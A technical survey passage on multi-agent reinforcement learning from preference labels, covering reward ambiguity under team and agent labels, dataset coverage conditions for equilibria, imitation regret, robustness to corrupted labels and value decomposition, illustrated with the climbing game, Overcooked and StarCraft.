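Judges can also compare agents with one another. In the game that Kim and colleagues use, five boats guard a target against five faster ones, and the evaluator marks each guarding boat as good or poor. Every pairing of a good boat with a poor one counts as a comparison for the reward model, so five marks, three good and two poor, give six comparisons. This suits a swarm of identical boats but makes little sense in Forced Coordination, where one cook passes ingredients over the counter and the other cooks and serves, because the two jobs can't be judged by the same standard.

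Kim and colleagues measured how well reward models predicted the labels under three rules. For a rule that each boat must stay inside a circle, accuracy was 99.9% with either team labels or agent labels. Accuracy rose from 80.6% with team labels to 99.3% with agent labels for the rule against dangerous crossings, and from 84.0% to 94.7% for a rule that assigns one boat to each attacker. Agent labels helped most when the fault lay between particular boats. A person might find those cases harder to label than the program did, because it is not always obvious which of two boats caused a near-collision.

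The number of labels grows fastest when the judge compares agents at every step, as in *DPM*. With N agents and segments of T steps, Kou and colleagues count 2T · N(N − 1)/2 such labels for each pair of segments.

| What the judge compares | Labels for two 10-step segments, five agents | Must roles be comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole team | 1 | No |
| Each agent with itself | 5 | No |
| The whole team, and each agent with itself | 6 | No |
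| Every pair of agents at every step | 200 | Yes |

One ranking of five agents settles ten of these comparisons, so the judge would give 20 rankings instead of 200 separate answers. For thousands of segments, this is still practical only if the judge is a program or a language model.

### Rewards that fit the labels equally well

Suppose the judge compares whole games but the designers want a reward for each agent. They write the team reward as a sum, r̂ = r̂₁ + … + r̂ₙ, and fit it to the team labels. If R̂ᵢ(τ) is the total of r̂ᵢ over game τ, the Bradley–Terry log-odds of preferring τ to τ′ are

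Σᵢ R̂ᵢ(τ) − Σᵢ R̂ᵢ(τ′)

If we add a function fᵢ(s, a) of the state and joint action to each agent i's reward, with f₁ + … + fₙ = 0 everywhere, the additions cancel in both sums and the likelihood of every label stays the same. The designers therefore cannot distinguish the original rewards from the modified ones using team labels alone, however many they collect.

However, an agent that trains on its own part of the reward may behave very differently. In the climbing game, splitting each payoff equally gives each agent 5.5 in the cell worth 11. If we then add 6 to agent 1's reward whenever it plays row 3, and subtract 6 from agent 2's reward in the same cells, the total in every cell stays the same. But row 3 now gives agent 1 at least 6, and the other rows give it at most 5.5, so it always plays row 3. Agent 2 then does best in column 3, and the team settles on a cell with a payoff of 5,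 which is not an equilibrium of the shared table.

The ambiguity is harmless if every agent trains on the sum, because the fᵢ cancel there too. Designers who want separate rewards need another way to determine them. Making r̂ᵢ depend only on agent i's own action would reduce the fᵢ to constants in a one-step game, but such a model cannot represent the climbing game. If every payoff were a row score plus a column score, the cells worth 11 and 7 would have to add up to the same total as the two cells worth −30.

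Comparisons between agents have the opposite gap, since they determine how the boats in an episode differ but not whether the episode went well. The probability that a judge ranks boat i above boat j depends on r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ, so adding the same amount to every boat's reward in an episode doesn't change the fit. If every boat did well, the episode provides no comparison. Kim and colleagues add the learned reward to the original task reward, which supplies the missing information but requires a task reward. *DPM* supplies it by also comparing whole trajectories.

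Comparing each agent only with itself determines the individual rewards better, but not how much weight each agent should get relative to the others. The Bradley–Terry model bases the size of a difference on how consistently the teacher chooses. If one agent's teacher picks the better segment 73% of the time, the fitted difference in return is 1. If another agent's teacher picks the better one 95% of the time when the same amount is at stake, the fitted difference is 2.9. When the designers add the two rewards, the second agent counts almost three times as much, only because its teacher was more consistent. If a rule that never errs makes the choices, larger differences always fit better, so the relative sizes depend on details such as when the designers stop training.

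Rewards for single steps are ambiguous too, even with one agent, if the judge compares only returns. Suppose the cooks served every soup they took from a pot in all the recorded games. A model that gives 20 points for serving a soup then assigns every recorded game the same return as a model that gives 20 points for taking it from the pot. Cooks who train on the second model could collect their points and leave the soups on a counter. If that model also subtracted the points at the end for every unserved soup, the two models would assign the same return to every possible game. Without discounting, they would then have the same best joint policies and could differ only in how easily the agents learn. Kim and colleagues avoid dividing the learned reward among steps by giving it once, at the end of the episode.

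Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that if judges go by the total reward in a segment, even unlimited comparisons may not identify a reward with the right optimal policies. This can happen when a task can end at different times. Comparisons between equally long segments cannot reveal a constant bonus per step, and that bonus gives the agents a reason not to finish. It can also happen when a judge never errs, because the choices then show which segment is better but not by how much. For example, changing −30 to −1 in the climbing game does not change the order of the cells, but if each agent slips one time in five, the team should aim for 5 under the original table and for 11 under the altered one.

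People may not judge by total reward in the first place. Knox and colleagues propose that they judge by regret, which measures how far a segment departs from the best decisions:

regret(σ) = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

V* and Q* are the values under optimal behaviour, so a segment of optimal actions has zero regret. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher reward so far, but the researchers suspect that most readers would prefer the second. The regret model predicted the preferences they collected from people in a grid world better than total reward did, and it led to policies that matched those preferences better.

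Regret for one member of a team, unlike regret for a single agent, can be measured against either the best response to its partners' actions or its part in the best joint plan. If the agents in the climbing game play row 1 and column 2 and lose 30, agent 1 chose badly by the first standard but correctly by the second. A teacher who uses the first standard steers agent 1 towards row 2 and the equilibrium at 7, while one who uses the second steers it towards the payoff of 11. Designers who ask for judgements of individual agents should tell the judges which standard to use.

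### Reward models for team labels

One response to the coarseness of team labels is a more elaborate reward model. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAPT, a multi-agent version of *Preference Transformer* (2023). A transformer is a neural network that relates the items of a sequence to one another. In the single-agent version, the reward at a step can depend on everything that happened before it. For example, standing still can be sensible for a cook who has just filled the pot. Some steps can also count for more than others. MAPT chains transformers to capture dependencies over time and between teammates, and models the judge's preference with a weighted sum over agents and steps.

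Zhu and colleagues report that MAPT greatly improved performance on cooperative tasks and learned a reward that closely resembles one designed by experts. But Kou and colleagues found that its predictions failed to reproduce the true reward on a very hard StarCraft map. Differences in data may explain the disagreement, since Kou and colleagues deliberately mixed agents of unequal skill in the same team and used only 500 labelled pairs. If MAPT learns only from team labels, the way it divides the reward among agents reflects the network's design and training, not direct evidence of what each agent contributed.

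Kou and colleagues add that evidence by labelling each agent's part of the two segments as well as the whole. They train one predictor on both kinds of label and use its ratings to weight the agents. They then adjust the policies directly, without a reward model, towards the preferred segment and away from the rejected one. They reverse the weights in the rejected segment so that the policies move away mainly from what the weak agents did. Without this reversal, the average return on the medium-quality data for the same hard map fell from 8.9 to 7.0.

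On 21 of 24 datasets from twelve StarCraft maps, this method had a higher average return than a standard offline algorithm trained on MAPT's rewards. It averaged 9.5 against 5.8 on the hard map, and 13.0 against 0.5 on one of the easy maps. The result favours learning a policy directly from labels, at least with so few labels. It isn't evidence for the agent labels, because the researchers gave those to MAPT as well. The agent labels also came from a script that had access to the skill level of each agent's policy, which an ordinary judge would have to infer from the game.

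*DPM* also combines trajectory and agent comparisons, but it ranks teammates against each other and fits individual reward functions. Kang and colleagues report significant improvements over their baselines in StarCraft, including when the original reward is sparse. Some StarCraft teams include both fighters and healers, though, and ranking their actions requires a common measure for different jobs.

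*O-MAPL* dispenses with a separate reward model by using the fact that values imply a reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

It substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry model, fits the values to team comparisons and derives the policies from those values. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related approach for agents that play new games and receive a reward only at the end. Its model produces a team reward and individual rewards. If only whole trajectories are labelled, the individual rewards again depend on how the designers chose to split the team's value.

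### One teacher per agent

In their method, MAGPIE, Mu and colleagues collect labels only for individual agents. Each agent has its own teacher, who compares two segments by how well that agent filled its role, worked with the others and contributed to the common goal. They fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each agent's labels to learn a reward r̂ᵢ(s, a), which may depend on the full state and the joint action. All the agents train on a team reward, the sum of the individual ones, so the ambiguity of individual rewards does no direct harm, although the relative weights of the agents remain uncertain.

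The method also penalises individual models whose sum contradicts a teacher. If teacher i prefers segment σ⁺ to segment σ⁻, the loss for agent i's model is

Lᵢ = −log P(σ⁺ ≻ᵢ σ⁻) + λ max( 0, R̂(σ⁻) − R̂(σ⁺) )

where R̂ is the learned return summed over all agents. Suppose agent 1's model gives the preferred segment 3 and the other 2, but the totals for the team are 8 and 10. The first term is then 0.31, and the penalty, with the λ of 0.02 that the researchers use, is 0.04. The penalty makes the summed reward agree with the labels but cannot show whether the labels agree with the true return. If two teachers prefer different segments, no sum can satisfy both.

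Mu and colleagues train the agents with QMIX, an algorithm that builds a team value from the agents' individual values. During training, they collect new labels and rescore stored experience.

They prove that any joint policy that maximises the summed reward is a Nash equilibrium under the true team reward, provided that the individual models match the teachers' preferences perfectly. Two of the assumptions already contain most of this result. Under Assumption 4, when one agent changes its policy, that agent's teacher prefers the new behaviour if and only if the team's true expected return has risen. Each teacher must therefore judge team performance perfectly, at least for changes by its own agent, and recognise the better policy even when that policy has an unlucky game.

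In the first theorem, each agent in turn tries other policies and keeps any change that its teacher prefers. Under Assumption 4, this is the familiar argument for taking turns with a shared return, and the same proof would work with one teacher for the whole team.

The theorem about the summed reward also needs Assumption 7, which states that any change an agent's teacher prefers raises the sum of all the agents' individual returns. Suppose a joint policy maximises that sum, but one agent could still raise the true return. By Assumption 4 its teacher would prefer the change, and by Assumption 7 the change would raise the sum, which is impossible because the sum is already at its maximum. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that teachers who watch one agent approve only of changes that help the team, and whether they do is the hard question. Mu and colleagues also argue that it is enough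 for the team reward to increase with every individual reward, but this fails when a change helps one agent and hurts another. For example, if agent 1 gains 1 and agent 2 loses 3, their sum falls.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the summed reward may be highest at the wrong equilibrium. In the climbing game, suppose each agent's model gives half of the true payoff in every cell except the best one, where the two outputs add up to 6.5 instead of 11. If only one agent changes its action, the sum rises exactly when the true payoff does. The assumptions therefore hold for deterministic policies, which are the policies counted in the proof of the first theorem. But the sum is highest in the cell with a true payoff of 7. A judge who compared whole-team results would reveal the error by preferring the cell worth 11 to the cell worth 7.

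Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three tasks in a simple particle environment. In one, three identical agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In another, a stationary speaker sees the target and signals to a listener who has to find it. In the third, two agents with different partial information must both reach their targets. The researchers generated all the preferences with role-specific rules and compared MAGPIE with QMIX trained on the true task reward. Averaged over five random seeds, MAGPIE learned slightly more slowly than QMIX and finished slightly lower on the landmark task, and its results were close to QMIX's on the other two. Its results also stayed close to QMIX's when the landmark task had up to six agents.

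The fourth test was a simulated production line for mobile phones. Three agents control surface mounting, assembly and testing, and each chooses a low, medium or high speed. New tasks arrive at random, and faster work uses more energy. The true reward at each step is 0.5 for every finished task, minus 1 for every task that overflows a buffer, and minus 0.02 times the energy cost. MAGPIE again ended close to QMIX trained on the true reward, whether the teachers compared segments of 5, 10 or 20 steps. Longer segments made learning slightly faster.

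MAGPIE added little training time (for example, 13.6 hours instead of 13.5 on one particle task), but its labels came from rules, which took no human time. Each round of labelling used 300 pairs per agent. A human teacher who took ten seconds per pair would need 50 minutes per agent in each round.

Mu and colleagues also report that MAGPIE consistently outperformed MAPT and a plain model of the team reward. But to imitate an overloaded judge, they gave these two methods a random team label whenever the individual teachers disagreed. If three teachers judged independently, they would agree on a quarter of the pairs, and the team labels for the rest would be random. Real agreement was probably higher, since the teachers' rules share goals, but the disadvantage could still be large. MAGPIE also received one label per agent for each pair, while the other methods received one in total. The result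 supports using individual teachers if team judges are that unreliable. A fairer test would have people judge both the teams and the individual agents, with the same total time for each.

Removing the consistency penalty made little difference apart from slight instability late in training. Mu and colleagues explain that their rules already account for each agent's contribution to the team, so violations of Assumption 7 are rare. On the production line, for example, the rule for the surface-mounting agent subtracts points when the buffer at the assembly stage overflows. Without that term, the agent's teacher could prefer a fast machine that overloads the next stage, and Assumption 4 would fail. Human teachers would need similar instructions about how their agent affects the others, and following them would restore some of the work that having separate teachers was meant to save.

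## Which joint behaviour the data must cover

Judges can compare only recorded behaviour. In offline training, the agents also learn only from these recordings and play no new games. How much behaviour a dataset can leave out depends on what the designers want from the team, and data that is sufficient for training one agent can be too narrow for several.

### Three degrees of coverage

Zhang and colleagues define three conditions on a dataset, given a target Nash equilibrium π*. Single-policy coverage requires enough data on π* itself. Unilateral coverage also requires enough data on every joint policy in which one agent switches to any other policy while the rest keep to π*. Uniform coverage requires enough data on every joint policy.

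If the target in the climbing game is row 1 with column 1, single-policy coverage requires only the cell worth 11. Unilateral coverage requires all of row 1 and column 1, which is five cells, and uniform coverage requires all nine. The gap between unilateral and uniform coverage grows quickly with the number of agents. A one-step game for n agents with k actions each has kⁿ joint actions, of which 1 + n(k − 1) differ from the target in at most one agent's action. For five cooks with six actions each, that is 26 out of 7,776. In longer games, unilateral coverage also includes the states that a deviation leads to, such as a two-cook kitchen where one cook has left a soup on the wrong counter while the other still follows the plan.

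Large problems have too many states to count in this way. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe each state and joint action by a list of features, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. They define U(π) as the uncertainty about rewards and transitions, summed over the steps of a game that the agents play with π. The three conditions require these quantities to be small:

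- single-policy: U(π*)
- unilateral: max over i and πᵢ of U(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ)
- uniform: max over π of U(π)

Every recorded step provides information about transitions, but only the differences between the two trajectories in a compared pair provide information about rewards. A dataset that contains only copies of one game, even an excellent one, is therefore useless for fitting a reward.

The definition is flawed here because comparisons never determine a constant added to every reward. In a one-step game where each joint action has its own parameter, the reward part of U therefore stays well above zero however many labels the designers collect. The choice of policy depends only on differences in reward, so the condition should measure uncertainty about those differences. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) states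 the condition in that form.

### Two games with the same data

Zhang and colleagues use two games with opposed interests to prove that single-policy coverage is not enough. Agent 1 picks a row to maximise the payoff, and agent 2 picks a column to minimise it.

| | Game A, column 1 | Game A, column 2 | Game B, column 1 | Game B, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

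Suppose the dataset contains only row 1 with column 1 and row 2 with column 2. Both are worth 0.5 in both games, so each preference label is equally likely to favour either one. In game A, row 1 with column 1 is the equilibrium, because if agent 1 switched, it would get 0, and if agent 2 switched, the number would rise to 1. In game B, either agent would gain 0.5 by switching away from that joint action, and the equilibrium is row 2 with column 2. The data cover the equilibrium of each game, but the labels have the same distribution in both, so collecting more of them cannot distinguish the games.

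Mixing actions doesn't help. If the learner's policy plays row 1 with probability p and column 1 with probability q, its Nash gap is (2 − p − q)/2 in game A and (p + q)/2 in game B. The two gaps add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. A single agent would not have this problem, because if its data cover the best policy, it can avoid every action they don't cover. With several agents, whether a joint policy is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs of actions that nobody took.

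With unilateral coverage, Zhang and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium can be found. For every candidate joint policy π, their algorithm calculates a cautious low estimate of each agent's return, Lᵢ(π), and a generous high estimate of what that agent could get from a best response, Hᵢ(π₋ᵢ). It then outputs the policy π̂ that minimises

Σᵢ [ Hᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − Lᵢ(π) ]

With high probability, this sum is at least as large as the true Nash gap of π. At π* the true gap is zero, so the sum consists only of estimation error, which is small if the data cover π* and every deviation from it by one agent. The sum for π̂ can't be larger than the sum for π*, so the gap of π̂ is small as well. In symbols,

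Nash gap(π̂) ≤ C · max over i and πᵢ of U(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ)

where C grows with the number of features and the length of the game. The algorithm has to compare all joint policies, which makes it a tool for the proof and not a practical method.

Unilateral coverage doesn't guarantee the team optimum either. A dataset made up of row 2 and column 2 of the climbing game has unilateral coverage of the equilibrium worth 7 but doesn't contain the cell worth 11.

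### When the agents share one reward

A team with one shared reward can often manage with less, provided that a central learner compares whole joint policies. Such a learner can treat the team as a single agent. Let L(π) be the lowest return of π that is consistent with the data, measured relative to some recorded policy because comparisons determine only differences. The learner picks the π̂ with the highest L. If π* is the team optimum, then

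J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ J(π*) − e

where e is the uncertainty about π* alone, and single-policy coverage makes it small. No joint policy has a higher return than π*, so no agent can gain more than e by deviating from π̂, which is therefore an approximate equilibrium too. The argument still holds when each trained agent acts only on its own observations, since the learner can restrict its search to policies of that kind. In the climbing game, comparisons between the cells worth 11 and 5 are enough for this learner to choose 11. It never needs to find out about the −30.

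That argument assumes the recordings include the team optimum. If every recorded team plays for 7, a cautious central learner will do about as well as those teams, but checking whether 7 is an equilibrium requires data on what happens when each agent deviates alone. Checking whether two agents could do better by switching together also requires data on joint deviations.

The argument also fails when the agents have separate reward models, because their interests may then conflict as they do in the counterexample. It fails too when nobody compares joint policies. Suppose half the recorded games are row 1 with column 1, half are row 2 with column 2, and each agent copies its own recorded actions. Each agent then picks its first and second actions equally often, independently of the other, so their actions mismatch in half of the new games, which score −30. The recorded games averaged 9, but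 the new games average −10.5.

Finally, a team may need data on deviations from optimal play because they will happen in use. If one cook is a person, or a robot that sometimes makes mistakes, the other will face kitchen states that never arise when both play optimally. The designers then need recordings of good play from those states, even though both cooks have the same goal.

### Four datasets

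Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by varying which teams played the recorded games. They trained expert teams with ordinary reinforcement learning and kept early versions of the agents as rookies. They then built datasets of equal size by mixing games from four kinds of team: all experts, all rookies, agents acting at random, and experts with one rookie. The last kind provides unilateral deviations. The 960 Overcooked games gave 9,600 labelled pairs. The agents learned with VDN, which adds up the agents' individual values to get a team value.

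The table gives average returns under the true reward. In Spread, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other knows.

| Dataset | Experts : one rookie : all rookies : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
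| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

In Overcooked, training only on expert games produced the worst team, with a return of 35.3. Replacing a quarter of those games with games that included one rookie raised the return to 221.8. The choice of data made no difference in Spread. In a fourth task, Tag, where three agents chase a faster one, the share of expert games mattered more than variety. The researchers attribute this to the precise movements Tag requires.

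These results only weakly support the theory, although Zhang and colleagues present them as confirmation. Overcooked has a shared reward, so the theorem about single-policy coverage does not show that experts-only data must fail there. Data from a few rookies also falls far short of covering "every deviation by one agent". In Reference, adding random games produced the full improvement, and games with one rookie brought no further improvement.

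The reward model probably explains the result in Reference. When experts are compared only with experts, the games differ too little for the model to learn what makes a game good. The researchers standardised the predicted and true rewards, then measured the squared error between them at each step. On this scale, unrelated predictions would score 2. In Reference the error was 2.33 with experts only and between 1.09 and 1.19 with the other mixes.

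The reward model's error does not explain the result in Overcooked, where the experts-only model had the lowest error of the four, at 1.72, and the diversified one had 2.04. Error is a poor guide there because a model can give the points at the wrong step and still rank games almost correctly. It also seems likely that the agents needed examples of recovering from mistakes. Expert cooks may repeat nearly the same game, so their recordings don't show what to do after a small slip. A game with one rookie contains many slips and an expert's responses to them. Random cooks seldom get far enough to produce a useful example. The experiment cannot show whether the mix of recordings mattered for the reward model or for the agents' training, because both used the same recordings. Fitting the reward on one mix and training the agents on another would separate the two explanations.

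MABCQ, an algorithm limited to actions the recorded teams were likely to take, showed a similar pattern in Overcooked, scoring 239.3, 215.0, 50.3 and 1.1 on the four datasets. A third algorithm, MAIQL, scored only 16.6 on the diversified data and 0 on the rest, so good coverage is not enough for every method.

The approach also did not scale well. In Spread with seven agents, the return per agent was −25.5 with the Mix-Unilateral data and −26.3 with expert data only, both worse than the −23.6 that agents got by moving at random.

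### The density penalty and the smoothing term

The Overcooked scores also depended heavily on the penalty for unusual actions. Zhang and colleagues add this penalty, β log π_b(s, a), to the standardised learned reward, where π_b is the policy that imitates the recorded games. On the diversified data, the return rose from 0 without the penalty to 238.9 at β = 10, and at β = 100 all ten runs scored 240, or twelve soups. In Tag, the return rose from 4.1 without the penalty to 29.5 at β = 100. The effect was much smaller in Reference, where the return was −19.7 without the penalty and −18.3 at best.

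A larger β almost never hurt performance, because the researchers limited the penalty to 10 points a step. But with this limit, every joint action with a probability below 37% under π_b gets the full penalty at β = 10, as does every one below 90% at β = 100. The best Overcooked teams were therefore close to imitating the most common recorded behaviour, and it's unclear how much the learned reward contributed. A team trained on the penalty alone would be the natural control.

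The smoothing term addresses a different problem. Since labels don't determine how a game's total divides among its steps, a reward model may put it all in the last step or in a few arbitrary ones, which makes it hard to learn from. The model can also learn to recognise experts by a habit, such as a typical opening move, and reward the habit. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on jumps between neighbouring steps to the cross-entropy loss:

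L = cross-entropy + (α / Var(r̂)) · E[ Σₜ ( r̂(sₜ, aₜ) − r̂(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) )² ]

Dividing by the variance of the predictions prevents the model from reducing the penalty by simply shrinking all its rewards.

Smoothing had mixed results. It improved the return from −22.2 to −20.8 in Spread and from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference. In Tag, the team did slightly better without it (30.8 against 28.9), and in Overcooked every run without it scored 240. The true reward in Tag and Overcooked comes in isolated bursts, so a smooth reward does not match it, although that mismatch alone need not make the smooth reward harder to learn from. A very small α also helped the model predict labels, but the α of 1 that the researchers used in the three particle tasks made its predictions slightly worse than no smoothing.

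### Learning from demonstrations

The same question arises when the designers have demonstrations by an expert team instead of comparisons. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a coordinator that recommends an action to each agent, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The coordinator learns a policy σ from recordings of an expert coordinator σ_E. If everyone follows the recommendations, a natural measure of success is the value gap:

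maxᵢ [ Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ) ]

But a driver may ignore a recommended detour. The regret of σ is the most that any agent could gain by deviating from its recommendations while the others follow theirs:

regret(σ) = maxᵢ max over φᵢ of [ Jᵢ(σ, φᵢ) − Jᵢ(σ) ]

Here φᵢ is a rule by which agent i replaces its recommended actions. The regret gap is regret(σ) − regret(σ_E).

A learner can have a small value gap and a very large regret gap. In the game that Tang and colleagues construct, agent 1 can leave the expert's path at the first step and reach a state that the expert team never visits. A learner that recommends a bad action in that state can still match the expert's behaviour perfectly as long as every agent obeys, but its regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game, H. More demonstrations do not help, because none of them would contain that state.

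Playing in the environment doesn't supply the missing information either, because it shows where a deviation leads but not what the expert would have recommended there. Tang and colleagues examine two conditions that do supply it. One is that the expert visits every state with a probability of at least c. If joint behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the recorded joint actions, has an average error of ε, its regret gap is then of order εuH/c, where u bounds the loss from one wrong step. But c can shrink exponentially as games get longer. Their algorithm MALICE removes c from the bound by giving more weight to recorded states that a deviation would make common. The gain is smaller than it looks because ε is now the error after reweighting, which is hard to reduce if those states are rare in the data.

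The other condition is that the learner can query an expert. In BLADES, the learner simulates deviations and asks the expert what to recommend in the resulting states. BLADES achieves a regret gap of order εuH without any assumption about coverage. For Overcooked, the designers would let one cook wander off and ask an expert what the other should do next, which probably takes less effort than waiting for the situation to appear in recordings.

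As with comparisons, designers who control all the agents and give them one reward mostly need a small value gap, which standard imitation methods can achieve. The regret gap matters when a team member has aims of its own.

Later work measures how much data this takes. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) express coverage as a coefficient that is large when one agent's deviation leads to states that are rare in the expert's games. They prove that the amount of data needed by any method that learns only from recordings depends on this coefficient. Two of their algorithms query the expert. One gets within ε of a Nash equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries, but it needs a procedure that computes best responses. The other works without that procedure but takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ queries, so halving ε multiplies the number of queries by 256 instead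 of 16.

The first results for recordings alone left a gap between the number of demonstrations proved necessary and the number proved sufficient. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) reports that a follow-up closed this gap by showing that the number must grow at least in proportion to C/ε², where C is a version of the coverage coefficient, and that behavioural cloning achieves this rate. A better way of copying the same recordings would therefore gain little, and designers would do better to collect different recordings or ask the expert questions.

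### Corrupted labels

So far we have assumed that annotators label honestly, though they sometimes make mistakes. Nika and colleagues instead assume that an attacker reads the whole dataset and then alters a fraction ε of the comparisons, arbitrarily changing both trajectories and labels. This is worse than careless judging because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for random mistakes, whereas an attacker can target the few comparisons that matter most.

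Their algorithms first fit each agent's reward with a method designed to withstand such outliers. They then follow the same plan as Zhang and colleagues, with low estimates of what each agent gets, high estimates of what it could get, and a search for the joint policy with the smallest difference. How much damage remains depends on coverage. With n agents and m comparisons, the Nash gap is at most of order

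- nε + n/√m under uniform coverage (very nearly)
- n√ε + n/√m under unilateral coverage, after enough optimisation steps

If an attacker controls 1% of the data, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1. Under unilateral coverage, the designers would have to reduce the corrupted share to a quarter of its size to halve its contribution to the bound. Nobody knows whether √ε is the best possible rate under this coverage, but the researchers note that it matches known results for single agents.

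Uniform coverage gives a better rate, but its full bound contains a factor that grows like e^H, where H is the number of steps in the game. This factor is already about 22,000 for ten steps, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a 400-step game of Overcooked. Nika and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unknown how well their methods would work in practice.

Both algorithms must also search all joint policies. To avoid this, the researchers settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and no agent can gain by committing in advance to ignore it. An algorithm can find one in quasi-polynomial time, far faster than an exhaustive search, with the same √ε dependence. However, the agents then need a common signal when they act, such as a shared random seed, and the result may still be far from the team optimum.

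### Staying close to the recorded joint actions

The theorems rely on searches that are impossible at the scale of StarCraft. Practical offline methods mostly try to keep the agents near behaviour in the data. This is difficult for a team because every agent can stay near its own recorded actions while the joint action is not in the data.

*O-MAPL*, which fits the team's values directly to comparisons, handles this by letting those values decide which recordings each agent copies. A KL term in the objective keeps the policy close to the recorded one. Each agent then learns to imitate its own recorded actions, with the weight

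exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β )

on each step. Q and V are values for the whole team, so an agent copies an action more strongly if the joint action was a good one.

Agents who do this separately provably arrive at the best set of individual policies for the team's weighted imitation problem. These policies can still earn a low return, because the objective is only to match the weighted recordings. In the climbing game, with half the data at 11, half at 7 and exactly correct values, each agent plays its first action 73% of the time at β = 4. The agents mismatch so often that they average −5.4. At β = 1, each plays it 98% of the time and the average is 9.6. A small β is therefore important when the recordings mix different ways of coordinating, but it also makes the agents rely more on values that may be wrong.

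The StarCraft experiments used 2,000 labelled pairs of games per task, with the game from the better dataset always labelled as preferred. O-MAPL won more often in all 19 tasks than a two-stage method that fits a reward model and then trains on it. In the *corridor* task, O-MAPL won 93.2% of games and the two-stage method won 49.0%. Plain imitation of the preferred games won 89.3% in *corridor* and beat the two-stage method on all six tasks with 20 agents, though O-MAPL beat imitation on every task by roughly 3 to 20 percentage points. With few labels and large teams, then, training on a learned reward can work worse than using no reward at all, which is a reason to always include imitation as a baseline.

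O-MAPL had a higher win rate with labels from a language model than with labels from the rule in 18 of the 19 tasks. One possible reason is that the rule ignores what happened in the game, so it ranks a strong team's defeat above a weak team's lucky victory. The language model received a description of how each game went.

Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared the main ingredients of offline training in 16,384 runs, using known rewards instead of learned ones. Weighted imitation, which O-MAPL uses to obtain its policies, was more reliable than moving each policy towards the highest estimated value while penalising departures from the data. The second approach can work better for a single agent, because a slightly new action is sometimes an improvement. In a team, however, small departures by individual agents combined into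 joint actions that were missing from the data, and performance fell sharply. The rule the agents used to learn values made little difference.

How the algorithm combined the agents' values mattered a great deal. Neural networks that combine them flexibly are notoriously unstable offline. Lee and colleagues trace this to the update target, which includes γ times a later estimate, so a network that amplifies errors by more than 1/γ makes them larger with every update. On recordings of expert play, such networks' estimates grew exponentially, while a plain sum of the agents' values remained stable. The policies then learned from the inflated estimates, which made the problem worse.

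The remedy is to rescale each batch by subtracting its mean value from both the estimate and its target, then dividing both by σ, the average distance from that mean. Because the algorithm treats the mean and σ as constants, the new loss is the old one divided by σ². Its minimum is in the same place, but the updates no longer explode when the values grow. With this change, the flexible network ranked first or second in 17 of 24 configurations.

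This conflicts with the design of O-MAPL, which uses a weighted sum on the grounds that a deeper network overfits small datasets. Each choice may be right for its own setting, since a few thousand comparisons contain much less information than a reward at every step. The rescaling could still be useful with learned rewards, because their scale varies with the judges' consistency. A training method sensitive to scale might be stable with one group of judges and diverge with another.

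## Training with a decomposed team value

VDN and QMIX, which Zhang and colleagues and Mu and colleagues used to train teams on learned rewards, combine a separate value for each agent into one value for the whole team. They do this because n agents with k actions each have kⁿ joint actions, which soon become too many for a table. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of StarCraft battles called SMAC, including one in which 27 marines fight 30 enemies. Each marine can move in four directions, stop, do nothing or attack one of the enemies, which gives 36 actions per marine and about 10⁴² joint actions.

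A neural network can avoid the table by taking the joint action as an input and returning one number. But the algorithm must still search all the joint actions for the highest number, and the marines can't do that separately during a battle. Value decomposition gives each agent i an individual value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), which depends only on its own history hᵢ and action aᵢ, and a combining function turns these values into the team value Q_tot. Each marine then compares only its own 36 values.

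### The individual-global-max condition

Separate choices work only if they lead to the joint action with the highest team value. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this the individual-global-max condition, or IGM:

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

Here h contains all the agents' histories and a is the joint action. The condition also reduces the computation in training, because Q-learning needs the highest value in the next state, and the algorithm can find it one agent at a time.

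IGM applies to the estimated team value, so it does not guarantee that the agents choose well if the estimate is wrong. It can hold for the true payoffs of the climbing game, provided the individual values are highest for row 1 and column 1, but such values are difficult to learn. With partial observation, values that satisfy IGM may not exist. For example, suppose a cook should fetch a dish when the pot is full and an onion when it is empty. If the cook cannot see the pot, no single ranking of its actions is right in both cases.

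### VDN adds the values

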